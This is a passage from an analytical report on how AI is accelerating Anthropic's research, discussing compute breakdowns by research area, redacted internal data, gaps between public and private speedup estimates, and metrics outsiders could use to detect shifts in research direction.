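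Anthropic also published one breakdown of research compute by subject. In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6% of the compute used for AI research and development and about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research and development. If the second total is part of the first, AI-driven work used at most about half the compute, because otherwise its safety work alone would exceed 6% of the total. AI-driven research also had a different mix of subjects from the rest. The breakdown covers only one week and doesn't divide non-safety work among pre-training, data, post-training and inference.

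No published figures appear to show whether Anthropic moved people or chips towards research that needs little compute as its researchers became more productive. METR saw internal records that might have shown this, including training compute by area and progress in data and inference efficiency. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had redacted what was driving the acceleration because the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his statement, in which he also promises Anthropic's own analysis of its pace.

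### Figures that would show a shift

Anthropic has proposed that laboratories regularly report how much compute they devote to AI research and development, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Quarterly figures would help to test Tadepalli's argument if they separated compute for experiments from compute for final training runs and agent inference. Readers could tell whether research had changed direction only if the figures were also broken down by research area.

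A laboratory would also need to publish how it divides its labour, counting both staff time and agents' work. A list of recent improvements isn't enough, because results and effort can move in opposite directions, as in the two-direction model. Publishing the automation index by research area would show whether the kinds of work had changed or Claude had become more capable at each.

It would also help to know the share of experimental compute that goes to runs of different sizes, such as those below 1% of the largest training run and those above 10%. This is a better measure than average run size, which could fall simply because agents run thousands of tiny checks. If small runs took a growing share across all research areas, the laboratory would probably be relying more on small tests, but if the share grew mainly because data curation was expanding, the laboratory would be changing what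 it researched.

thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity here measures how uncertain a model is, after pre-training, about the next piece of text. If perplexity kept improving at its old rate while benchmark scores improved faster, the extra gain would likely come from post-training and inference. But better data, better network designs and more training compute all lower perplexity, so perplexity alone can't show how much each contributed.

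Published summaries can also leave out important doubts. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. An outside organisation would therefore need to check any figures about research directions against internal records.

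Anthropic's use of compute could also change for reasons unrelated to research productivity. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the company has delayed the start of its next pre-training run from November to January to improve security and alignment. If the share of compute used for pre-training fell during those weeks, Anthropic would seem to be moving towards research that needs little compute, when it had only postponed a large run.

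Another of Anthropic's new rules could provide a better test. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Researchers will then get a better assistant on a known date, with roughly the same chips as the day before. Anthropic could compare the number, size and subject of their experiments in the weeks before and after. That would show how researchers first use extra labour when compute is nearly fixed, though a few weeks would be too short to show how a laboratory reorganises its research.
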